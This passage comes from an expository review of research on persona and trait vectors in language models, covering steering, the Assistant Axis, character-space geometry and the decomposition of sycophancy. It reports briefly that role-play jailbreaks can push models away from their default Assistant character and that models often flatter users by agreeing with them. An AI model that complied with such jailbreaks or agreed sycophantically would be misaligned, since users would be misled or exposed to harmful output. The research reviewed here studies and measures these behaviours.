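J is a table of how much each score changes when each activation changes slightly. Suppose a direction v₀ has no effect on the later layers, so Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same is true if we add any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. For example, if the third coordinate has no effect on the later layers, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically even though their cosine similarity is only 0.2.

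Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and agreeableness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the trait vector changed the trait scores only slightly, by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also extracted a second vector for each trait, using the first principal component of the activations instead of the difference of means. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

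The experiments support less than the paper concludes. They compare one steered model with another, so two vectors that both did very little would also look equivalent. This could plausibly explain the pair at −0.54. The proof also requires a direction that the later layers ignore for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from how little the activations vary along them, and acknowledge that they didn't check whether later layers ignore these directions.

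Their own measurements of the next-token scores suggest that the later layers ignore much less. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the trait vector changed the scores by 54 to 105% as much as adding the trait vector did. They stress that this change was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the change from replacing the trait vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activations 1.41 times as far as adding the second vector does, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model ignored nothing. All five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. The lower ratios for Llama are better evidence that the model ignores part of the perpendicular vector.

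The more modest conclusion, that a trait score is too coarse to single out one vector, still holds. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide separate evidence from OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They could extract trait vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase of training. These earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished chat model towards the intended traits.

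"The warmth vector" is therefore best understood as one vector that raises warmth scores. This matters for any theory that builds characters out of traits, because the angle between a warmth vector and a rigour vector depends partly on how researchers extracted them.

### When one direction is too few

The difference of means returns only one direction, even if the trait needs several. Extraversion, for example, covers being talkative, feeling at ease with strangers and enjoying attention. Frising and Balcells suggest that averaging over such different tendencies may be one reason their vectors steered weakly.

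Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, look for the missing directions. They gave a model 350 maths problems, each with and without an instruction such as using emoji, and averaged the activations over the input. Then they trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights, w, are the most predictive direction, and they removed it from every list of activations:

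h′ = h − ((h · w) / |w|²) w

On the sheet of paper, removing the warmth direction from the tutor at (4, 3) leaves (0, 3). They trained a new classifier on what remained, removed its direction, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing. The removed directions together define a subspace, a smaller space inside the full one.

The method found 18 to 23 directions for each of six characters in Llama 3 8B, and 26 to 36 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the emoji character in Llama, the first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the difference of means and accounted for 58% of that difference's squared length. All 22 directions together accounted for 90%.

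To steer, Malik and ElSherief multiplied the part of the activations inside the subspace by a constant, instead of adding a fixed vector. In Llama this raised the emoji score by 71% or lowered it by 54%, compared with 30% and 17% for the difference of means. Some of the advantage may come from multiplying rather than from the extra directions. Their test of different numbers of directions is more informative. The average number of emoji per response rose from 9.5 with one direction to 13.5 with all of them, so most of the effect came from the first direction.

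The counts probably overstate how many directions a trait needs. Most of the six characters were simple instructions, such as writing in capitals or answering in Chinese, and only "frustrated" resembles a personality trait. The averages included the instruction's own words, which a classifier can detect whether or not the model acts on them. With thousands of activations and only a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can also separate almost any two groups it trains on, so researchers have to test it on examples it wasn't trained on before counting its direction.

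The method also misses some of the information that identifies a character. After Malik and ElSherief removed every direction it had found from Llama's activations, non-linear classifiers could still recognise the character 63 to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Extra directions can also remove information about the task, as the later ones did in the emoji test. It seems reasonable to start with one direction and add another only if it improves steering on new questions without making the answers worse.

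### Controls

A trait score can rise under steering for reasons unrelated to the trait. Any large steering vector disturbs the text, so the first control is a set of random vectors of the same length. The second is a vector computed by the same method from the same texts, but with the labels shuffled.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with random and shuffled controls at 109 settings. It also used a third control, with vectors that disrupted the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran random and shuffled controls. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not, so some of the gains in their survey may come from adding any vector to the model, whatever its direction.

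A single random vector is not enough for comparison. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random vector lowered the score for the target behaviour by about 7 and 8 percentage points at two of the higher strengths. The study's real vector raised the score by 24 and 34 points relative to the random one, but the effect of a weaker trait vector could easily have been hard to distinguish from the random vector's. Twenty or more random vectors would show the range of effects that chance produces.

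Comparing a warmth vector with random or shuffled vectors would not show that it is really a politeness vector. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a stricter control, a vector for a competing target built from the same data with the same recipe. For warmth, a researcher could build a politeness vector and check that it raises warmth less than the warmth vector does. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, each differs from their average by only 22% of its length, so nearly all of the push is common to both.

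Testing a vector on held-out questions helps show whether it works beyond the questions it came from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions for extraction and a different 20 for evaluation, with ten answers to each. The final test should also use questions that were not used to choose the layer and coefficient, since the best of 30 settings will look good partly by luck.

Every trait score should come with a coherence score, because a judge may rate text as very angry even when it no longer makes sense. A model can also lose ability while its text stays coherent. Anthropic found that subtracting trait vectors to correct a badly trained model could lower its score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge.

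Finally, a result shouldn't depend on one judge. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge although it was also one of the two models they studied. They compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on text from a third model, and the two judges gave similar curves for three traits. As they point out, this doesn't rule out a bias in gpt-oss-20b towards its own text.

Malik and ElSherief had two people score 120 responses that GPT-4.1-mini had also scored. The two people's scores correlated at 0.95 with each other and at about 0.79 with the model's. For the "frustrated" character, their correlations with the model were only 0.65 and 0.70, the lowest of the four characters checked. Researchers who study personality should therefore expect worse agreement than the overall figure suggests, and should have people score a sample for each trait.

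## Mapping the space that characters occupy

To see how a model's characters differ overall, researchers have the model play several hundred of them, compute a role vector for each, and look for the directions along which those vectors differ most. A list of trait vectors doesn't show these overall differences, because several of the vectors may point almost the same way, and the characters may differ mostly in something not on the list.

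### Principal components of role vectors

The usual tool is principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Suppose the imaginary sheet of paper, with warmth running to the right and rigour upwards, holds five characters: the tutor at (4, 3), the auditor at (0, 5), a jester at (8, 1), a midwife at (5, 5) and a bored clerk at (3, 1). Their average is (4, 3). Subtracting this from each position puts the tutor at (0, 0), the auditor at (−4, 2), the jester at (4, −2), the midwife at (1, 2) and the clerk at (−1, −2).

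The squared distances from the centre are 0, 20, 20, 5 and 5, which add up to 50. The auditor and the jester lie on a line through the centre that accounts for 40 of the 50. This line is the first principal component, and it explains 80% of the variance. The second component is perpendicular to the first, runs from the clerk to the midwife, and explains the other 20%. The first component runs from cold and rigorous to warm and lax because the five characters differ most in that direction, so neither component matches warmth or rigour alone. Different characters would give different components.

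Lu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, from analyst and gamer to ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge then sorted the responses by whether the model fully played the role, played along but still identified as an AI, or did not take on the role. The researchers built a separate vector from each of the first two groups that had at least ten responses, so one model might have both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector.

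They averaged the middle-layer activations over each group's responses, subtracted the mean of all the role vectors, and computed the principal components. They later repeated the procedure with 240 traits, using difference-of-means vectors.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components that explain 70% of the variance among roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
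| Components that explain 70% of the variance among traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

These numbers are small. A few hundred random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would need more than 200 components to reach 70%, so the characters share some structure.

The activations of two models have no common axes, so Lu and colleagues compared components by listing how closely each role aligned with a given component in each model and correlating the lists. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The models agreed less on later components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as a swarm or a hive to individuals such as a teenager (a correlation of 0.89), but Gemma's runs from informal to systematic roles and correlates with the others at less than 0.61. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and Gemma's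 is nearly unrelated to either.

The components of the trait vectors agreed better, with no correlation among the top three below 0.70. The first component runs roughly from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, impulsive and mercurial. The later role components are also less certain because Lu and colleagues named them from the roles at each end, and they acknowledge that confirming the names would require steering experiments.

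### The Assistant Axis

In all three models, the first role component runs from roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator at one end to bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The Assistant lies almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues measured where the model's default activations fall between the lowest and highest roles on each of the ten leading components. On the first, the Assistant was 3% of the range from the end. On the other nine, it was 27 to 50% from the nearer end, where 50% is the midpoint. Characters in these models differ most in how far they are from the model's default.

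They then defined this direction more directly as the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component is above 0.71 in every model they studied. They recommend that other researchers use this subtraction because the first component of another model may not separate the Assistant from other characters.

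Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. Qwen, when told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in the same direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose whatever their role. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that try to get round safety training by assigning the model a harmful character.

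A model can also move along the axis without anyone steering it. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the three models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. The latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. This is some evidence that a model doesn't settle into a character and stay there, although the user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation.

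Beckmann and Butlin add a small experiment on Qwen. They replayed a conversation in which the model gradually came to talk as a conscious being, and held its activations near the Assistant end of the axis whenever it was writing. This barely changed its position on the axis while it was reading the user's messages. They infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns. If so, the axis describes whoever is speaking, as we would expect of a shared coordinate.

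One axis still leaves out a lot. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play different roles and asked it harmful questions. Its answers were generally more harmful in roles further from the Assistant (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But it gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles are at a similar distance from the Assistant.

The axis also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction on Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, chosen at random. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, so a small sample from the list is enough to recover it. The English axis's similarity to the other languages' axes averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

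Noise can't explain a gap that large. Two English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886, so if both languages had the same underlying axis, we would expect a similarity of about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one, though Chinese, at 0.62, was an exception. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts without a human check, and a stilted translation could change the character the model plays. In most languages the axis still pointed towards words connected with assistance, such as "recommendations". The Assistant axes therefore seem to be similar but not identical across languages. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the Assistant's internal features, reasonably uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction for the Assistant.

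### What "low-dimensional" depends on

The number of components and what they represent depend on the roles chosen. A list of 275 kinds of office worker would produce a different first component, because it would lack contrasts like the one between ghosts and consultants. Keeping two vectors for some roles also matters. The model still calls itself an AI in the "somewhat" responses, so mixing them with full performances adds variation between more and less Assistant-like text. At least 102 of the 275 roles contributed two vectors in Llama, and at least 188 did in Qwen. These pairs may have made the first component larger, but they probably aren't its main source, because the trait vectors had no such pairs and still produced a component with Assistant-like traits at one end.

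Keeping only enough components to explain 70% of the variance can also miss important differences between characters. In the example with five characters, one component is enough because it explains 80%. The tutor, the midwife and the clerk all score 0 on that component, although the midwife is warm and rigorous and the clerk is neither. In Llama, 19 components leave 30% of the variance spread over more than 350 others. A disposition that sets apart only a few roles, such as a willingness to deceive, could easily be in that 30%, and a safety researcher would care about it more than about the difference between the hive and teenager roles.

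The number of vectors also limits how many dimensions a study can find. After researchers subtract the average, 463 vectors can span at most 462 dimensions, so a study of this size could not have found the 1,000 or so that Africa and Irving hope for. A small sample will look compact almost regardless of how many dimensions the full space has. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports that eight persona vectors in each of its models amounted to between 1.85 and 3.74 independent directions. This shows that the vectors overlap, but it is little evidence of how many directions a longer list would add. Lu and colleagues accept that their list is probably incomplete, and Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional space promising but limited, since it came from one study of three open models.

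The components explain only 19 to 34% of the variance in ordinary chats, but this is not strong evidence that they miss much of a character. A role vector is an average over many questions, so whatever the model wrote about any one of them mostly cancels out. A single chat response is not averaged, so its specific content adds to the variance. Nearly all of the 18,777 chat responses that Lu and colleagues used also came from the Assistant, so they differ little in character.

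Some of what the components explain may not be character either. A ghost writes about graves and an analyst writes about data, whatever their personalities, so a component that separates ghosts from analysts will also pick up the subject matter. A fairer test would ask many characters the same questions and measure how much of the variation the components explain among characters that weren't used to build them.

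### Characters outside the sample

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* comes closest to such a test. The study derived 385 trait directions by prompting the model to act as fictional characters known for one extreme of a trait or the other. It then gave the model Wikiquote lines from 256 other characters and measured how far the activations pointed along each direction. This gave each character a profile of 385 numbers, which the researchers compared with ratings from volunteers who knew the character.

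The correlation was positive for 95% of the characters, with a median of 0.33. This is modest, but the quoted lines contained almost no trait words, so the model had to infer the traits from how the characters talked. Most of the failures were characters who talk differently from how they act. For example, Aladdin's clever lines made him look studious and disciplined, but the volunteers saw him as a spontaneous goof-off.

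The two main axes among these directions, intellect and warmth, explained 37% and 22% of the variance, and no other component reached 10%. The correlation with the volunteers' ratings of how traits go together was 0.77, and it fell only to 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms.

Some of this agreement comes from what the model has read about famous characters. On a matched set of 220 traits, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when the prompts named only the trait and no character. The study covers only one small model, and because it didn't steer the model, it can't show that the model uses these axes when it writes. It is still the best support so far for shared coordinates, because axes derived from one set of characters partly described another.

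### Where the space comes from

If post-training created this space, we would expect to find it only in chat models. Lu and colleagues looked for it in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. They gave the base model the text that the chat model had written in each role, and built role vectors from the base model's activations. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the chat model. The vectors for individual roles were even closer, above 0.99, probably because that comparison includes the large part that all role vectors share.

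Both models read the same text, so this shows only that the base model distinguishes the characters in the same way when it reads about them. Steering provides some evidence that these distinctions also affect what it writes. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described therapists and consultants, and less often people with a religious purpose. The Assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters that the base model already represented, and to become an AI only later.

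Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when such directions first appear, using four traits and 17 saved copies of OLMo 3 7B. A base model doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a man called Alex who, for example, wants to cause harm, and asked the model how he would act in a given situation. They found trait vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text.

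The effect of steering with the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens of training text, but humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining, perhaps because it takes more skill. The vectors for the four traits were already distinct when they first appeared, but all except sycophancy moved a long way before settling, and the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel. A map of the space made early in training would therefore distinguish the traits but show most of them far from their final positions.

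Later training mostly changed how strongly the vectors worked. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened most during preference optimisation, which trains a model on which of two answers people prefer. The results broadly held up in Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model whose earliest available copy dates from 1.4% of the way through its pretraining. The one clear exception was the chat version of Apertus, in which evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

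Four traits are too few to show when a whole character space forms, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open whether their findings about single traits also apply to complete characters. But together with the results from the base version of Gemma, their findings make it likely that pretraining creates most of the structure and that later training determines the model's position in it.

### Is the space flat?

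Principal components are straight lines, and steering by adding a vector also moves the activations in a straight line. Both would be misleading if the characters lay on a curved surface. The straight line from London to Tokyo runs through the Earth, while the shortest route along the surface, called a geodesic, is curved and longer. Similarly, the point halfway between two role vectors could be a set of activations that the model never produces when playing any character.

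Xu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They took 1,500 character descriptions from a synthetic collection, added 500 characters from literature, and had each character answer 40 questions about everyday situations. They recorded the activations at the end of each answer, subtracted those of the model with no character, and averaged the results. Retaining 99% of the variance took 200 to 500 principal components, compared with 4 to 19 for 70% in the role study.

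A curved surface can take up many straight dimensions and still have few of its own, as a crumpled sheet of paper fills three dimensions but remains two-dimensional. To estimate a surface's own dimensions, Xu and colleagues measured how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number on a line, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2 to the power of d in d dimensions. This method and another based on local variation agreed to within two dimensions, and produced the estimate of 15 to 23, depending on the model and layer.

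The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates can only be rough. In 20 dimensions, doubling the distance should multiply the number of neighbours by about a million, but there were only 2,000 characters. Estimates of this kind tend to be too low when points are this sparse.

To measure distance along the surface, Xu and colleagues linked each character to its nearest neighbours, around 110 in Llama, and found the shortest route through the links. They also rescaled the links, shortening those in directions in which neighbouring characters differ a lot and lengthening those in directions in which they differ little.

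The researchers measured curvature by comparing neighbourhoods. For two characters that are, say, 10 units apart, they paired the neighbours of one with the neighbours of the other so that the total distance was as small as possible. If the pairs are 8 units apart on average, the curvature is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, as on a sphere, where routes that start side by side converge. If they are 12 units apart, it is −0.2, as on a saddle, and if they are 10 units apart, it is 0, as on a flat sheet. Professions such as teacher and doctor had positive curvature and formed dense clusters, while fictional characters had negative curvature and were scattered. The difference remained when the researchers compared only equally dense regions.

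The main test was whether characters that are closer together inside the model also behave more alike. Each of 10,000 triplets contained an anchor character, one from the 5% of characters that behaved most like it, and one from the 20% that behaved least like it. A distance measure's score was the share of triplets in which it placed the similar character closer to the anchor, so guessing would score 50%.

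| Distance measure | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line with rescaled directions | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Shortest route through neighbours | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Shortest route with rescaled directions | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The full method beat straight-line distance by 5 to 6 points in every model. But these triplets were easy by design, and even the best measure got about a third of them wrong. A character's position in this space, flat or curved, is only a moderate guide to how it behaves.

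Xu and colleagues sorted pairs of characters by how much longer the curved route was than the straight line. The curved measure raised accuracy on Llama from 63.8% to 65.2% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference, and from 58.9% to 70.6% for the quarter with the largest.

We would expect a curved surface to produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that there is one. The route's length also includes the rescaling, so it can be much longer than the straight line without any bending. A flat measure with rescaled directions accounts for about a third of the gain on Llama. In a separate comparison, a version of the paper's own method without the rescaling scored only 63.8%, below the flat measure, although it should be nearly the same as the version that scored 65.8% in the table. A flat cloud of points would also produce detours, because the route can only pass through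 characters in the sample. Running the same analysis on random points from a flat cloud of the same shape would show how much of the apparent curvature comes from these detours.

Xu and colleagues also steered the model along the curved routes, generating at least 20 turns of dialogue at each of ten points between the characters in 200 pairs. On the 50 pairs with the most curved routes, curved steering made replies at the same point more similar to one another than straight-line steering did (an average similarity of 0.72 against 0.58 on Llama). The two methods performed about equally well on pairs with nearly straight routes. Three psychology students rated the naturalness of 100 dialogues from 1 to 5, giving curved steering an average of 3.82 and straight-line steering 3.41.

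The curved route probably works because it passes near other characters in the sample. A straight line from a nurse to a pirate passes through their average, which may not resemble any character, while the curved route might pass near a ship's doctor. If so, real characters make better intermediate points than averages do, which could be true whether or not the space is curved.

The behavioural measure also calls for caution because Xu and colleagues built it themselves. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and two-thirds of the similarity score depends on a text-comparison model that could be affected by style as well as conduct. They also chose the layer by its accuracy on the triplets, though on a held-out set of characters. Human raters agreed with the automatic labels on 86% of the 200 triplets they checked, and the curved measure still did better when the researchers counted only multiple-choice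 answers, so the text comparison alone doesn't explain the result. But all three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and each character is represented by a single average, which leaves out how it changes from one conversation to the next.

The flat approximation is much simpler and introduces little error when characters are close together. A developer who wants a character between two very different ones should check the result more carefully, and could try steering towards a third character that lies between them.

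## Breaking one character into its parts

A role vector gives a character's position among the others, but it doesn't list the traits that put the character there. To find them, researchers write the vector as a weighted sum of trait vectors plus a remainder:

c = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + r

Here c is the character's vector measured from an average character, each v is a trait vector, each weight w is the amount of that trait, and r is the remainder.

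### Weights and the remainder

Suppose warmth is (1, 0, 0) and patience is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. A nurse has 0.8 units of warmth, 1.0 unit of patience, and 0.9 units of something that neither vector covers, so her vector is (1.4, 0.8, 0.9). A researcher knows only these three vectors and wants to recover the weights on warmth and patience.

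The simplest method is to drop a perpendicular from the nurse to each trait's line, as for the tutor and auditor. When the trait vectors have length 1, the distance along each line is found by multiplying the nurse's vector by the trait's, number by number, and adding the products. This gives 1.4 for warmth and 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.48 for patience. Both are too high because patience points partly along warmth, so each measurement includes some of the other trait. Combining 1.4 of warmth with 1.48 of patience gives (2.29, 1.18, 0), which overshoots the nurse in both directions.

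Least squares avoids this by choosing all the weights together, so that the remainder is as short as possible. The shortest remainder is perpendicular to every trait vector, which gives one equation per trait:

w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1.4

0.6w₁ + w₂ = 1.48

Subtracting 0.6 times the first equation from the second gives 0.64w₂ = 0.64, so w₂ = 1.0 and w₁ = 0.8, which are the true weights. The remainder is (0, 0, 0.9). Its squared length is 0.81 and the nurse's is 3.41, so the two traits leave 24% of the nurse's squared length unexplained.

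The weights depend on which traits are on the list. The nurse's weight for warmth is 0.8 when patience is on the list. Without patience, it would be 1.4 and the remainder would rise to 43%.

Weights also become unstable when two trait vectors nearly coincide. Suppose the similarity between warmth and kindness is 0.95 and a character measures 1.4 on both lines. Least squares gives each trait a weight of 0.72. If noise raises the kindness measurement to 1.5, the weights become −0.26 for warmth and 1.74 for kindness. The fitted sum barely changes, but the character now appears kind and slightly cold. This is another reason to merge redundant traits.

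A small remainder means little if the list of traits is long. On average, k independent trait vectors explain a share k/d of a random vector in d dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, a list as long as Lu and colleagues' 240 traits would explain about 6% of a random vector, and 4,096 independent vectors would explain all of it. Unrelated traits make a better comparison than random vectors, because trait vectors from one model tend to have something in common.

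### Directions for two traits at once

Zai and colleagues made this comparison with pairs of traits. They used eight "cognitive functions" from a theory that goes back to Carl Jung, in which thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition each have an introverted and an extraverted form. The theory has weak support in psychology, and they used it only as a set of labels. They had models role-play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire that scored all eight functions.

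To get the direction for one function, they took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, had the model answer five open questions as each of them, and took the difference of means. For a joint target such as introverted thinking plus extraverted intuition, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores. This gave a new direction that didn't have to be a combination of the two single-function directions. They then used least squares to see how much of it those two explained.

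They did this for 12 pairs in three models and reported the length of each remainder, where the joint direction has length 1. Those lengths have to be squared to compare them with the 24% above. A remainder of length 0.38, for example, is only 14% of the squared length. The averages are:

| Share of the joint direction left unexplained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its own two functions | 16% | 13% | 7% |
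| By unrelated functions | about 62% | about 62% | about 18% |

Two functions would explain almost none of a random vector, so the joint directions are mostly sums of their parts, more so than the paper's phrase "substantial residual components" suggests. Gemma's low figure is less informative because even unrelated functions explain most of each joint direction in that model. The fit also varied a lot between pairs. Introverted intuition plus extraverted thinking left 6% or less unexplained in every model, while introverted sensing plus extraverted intuition left 36 to 46%. In Gemma, the second pair had a negative weight for intuition, although the researchers had selected characters with more of it.

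Some of the good fit may come from reusing characters across the single and joint directions. A character near the top on the total is probably near the top on at least one of the two functions. If half of the joint group came from the top thinkers and half from the top intuitives, the joint average would be close to a mixture of the two single averages, however the model represents the traits. In Gemma, one of the two weights was 0.15 or less for half of the pairs, which could happen if one function's characters dominated the joint group. Small groups would worsen the fit, because with only ten characters, individual quirks would enlarge the remainder. Using different characters for the single and joint directions would remove the effect of reuse, and larger groups would reduce the effect of individual quirks.

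The study also doesn't show whether the remainder affects behaviour. Steering Llama with the joint direction for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition moved both questionnaire scores, but Zai and colleagues didn't steer with the fitted sum to see whether it had the same effect. The scores also came from the steered model's answers about itself, which are a poor guide to how it behaves.

### Sycophancy as a composition

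The same method could explain an unwanted behaviour. People flatter or give in for different reasons, so sycophancy may be a mixture of more basic traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed five recipes based on the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to traits much like the Big Five and divides each of its six traits into four facets. In one recipe, someone agrees to keep the peace:

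sycophancy ≈ flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

In another, someone agrees in order to look good, which they write as social self-esteem plus patience minus modesty.

There is little evidence for these recipes so far. Jain and colleagues built vectors for sycophancy and the six broad traits from 200 pairs of contrasting texts each, in four models with at most 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy vector was most similar to extraversion, somewhat similar to honesty-humility, and only slightly similar to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. They suggest that modesty accounts for the similarity to honesty-humility, although one of their recipes subtracts modesty. Cosine similarities also have the same double-counting problem as the perpendiculars above. If the extraverted and sycophantic texts were both full of enthusiastic wording, that alone would make their vectors similar.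 Jain and colleagues left testing the recipes by steering for later work.

Studies of behaviour point more towards agreeableness. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters and respond to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. Each model also rated how agreeable each character was. In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. In gpt-oss-20b, the correlation was −0.48.

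The 0.87 was for Llama 3.1 8B, where agreeableness alone predicts about 75% of the variation between characters. But almost every character, however agreeable, was less sycophantic than the default Assistant, which agreed 36% of the time, compared with an average of 5% for the characters. Agreeableness may explain the differences between characters, but something else must explain why the Assistant is more sycophantic than nearly all of them. The study detected agreement by matching keywords, so it may have missed characters who agreed in other words.

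*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that chatbots people rated as more sycophantic also seemed more agreeable (a correlation of 0.47) and more extraverted (0.27), but not more open. Two parts of the scale were related to perceived neuroticism in opposite directions. Obsequiousness rose with it (0.17) and excitement fell (−0.16), so sycophancy as a whole had no clear relation to neuroticism. This supports the idea that different forms of sycophancy involve different combinations of traits, and that a single averaged combination would describe none of them well.

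Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three combinations of traits inside Gemma 2. The warm one combines gentleness, flexibility and dependence with low prudence. The flattering one combines flexibility and liveliness with low sincerity, and the fearful one combines flexibility and anxiety with low prudence. The model faced 948 situations involving social pressure, with a system prompt that was either neutral or written for one of the three combinations. Activations for the same situation under two different prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, because they mostly represent the situation itself. The researchers therefore subtracted the activations for the neutral version of each situation and studied the difference.

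From layer 14 onwards, a probe identified the kind of sycophancy every time. An LLM judge that read only the text and chose from five labels was right 57.8% of the time overall and only 18.7% of the time for the fearful kind. The probe's perfect score is weak evidence for three separate mechanisms, since the model had read a different system prompt in each case and a probe could pick up traces of the wording. Without system prompts, when the situations alone provoked each kind of sycophancy, a probe still reached 96.7%. This result may also reflect wording, because a situation that invites flattery uses different words from one that threatens a quarrel.

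The three vectors shared one large component and differed only in smaller ones, as we would expect if flexibility, which all three recipes include, contributed most to each vector. Adding a kind's eight leading directions to the neutral activations reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for flattering sycophancy, 86% for the warm kind and 40% for the fearful one. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as erasing the whole layer did, so the model must also represent sycophancy in other ways. These results don't test the recipes, because the study didn't build a vector for each facet and check whether their sum matched the kind's vector. That test would take one least-squares fit per kind, followed by steering with the fitted sum.

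### Sparse autoencoders

All of these decompositions depend on someone choosing the right traits. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns the parts from a model's activations instead. It rewrites the activations for each token, x, as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in activation space and each f is the strength of that item for this token. An item of the dictionary is usually called a feature. b is a constant. The network computes each f as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises:

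|r|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term is the squared length of the remainder, as in least squares. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. The penalty makes the network represent each token with only a few features, so that people have a chance of understanding each feature.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65%, but not all, of the variance in the activations. Some features responded to specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to sarcasm, deception or sycophancy. Templeton and colleagues stress that their set of features is incomplete. A bigger dictionary doesn't automatically find more parts, since about 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample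 of 10 million tokens.

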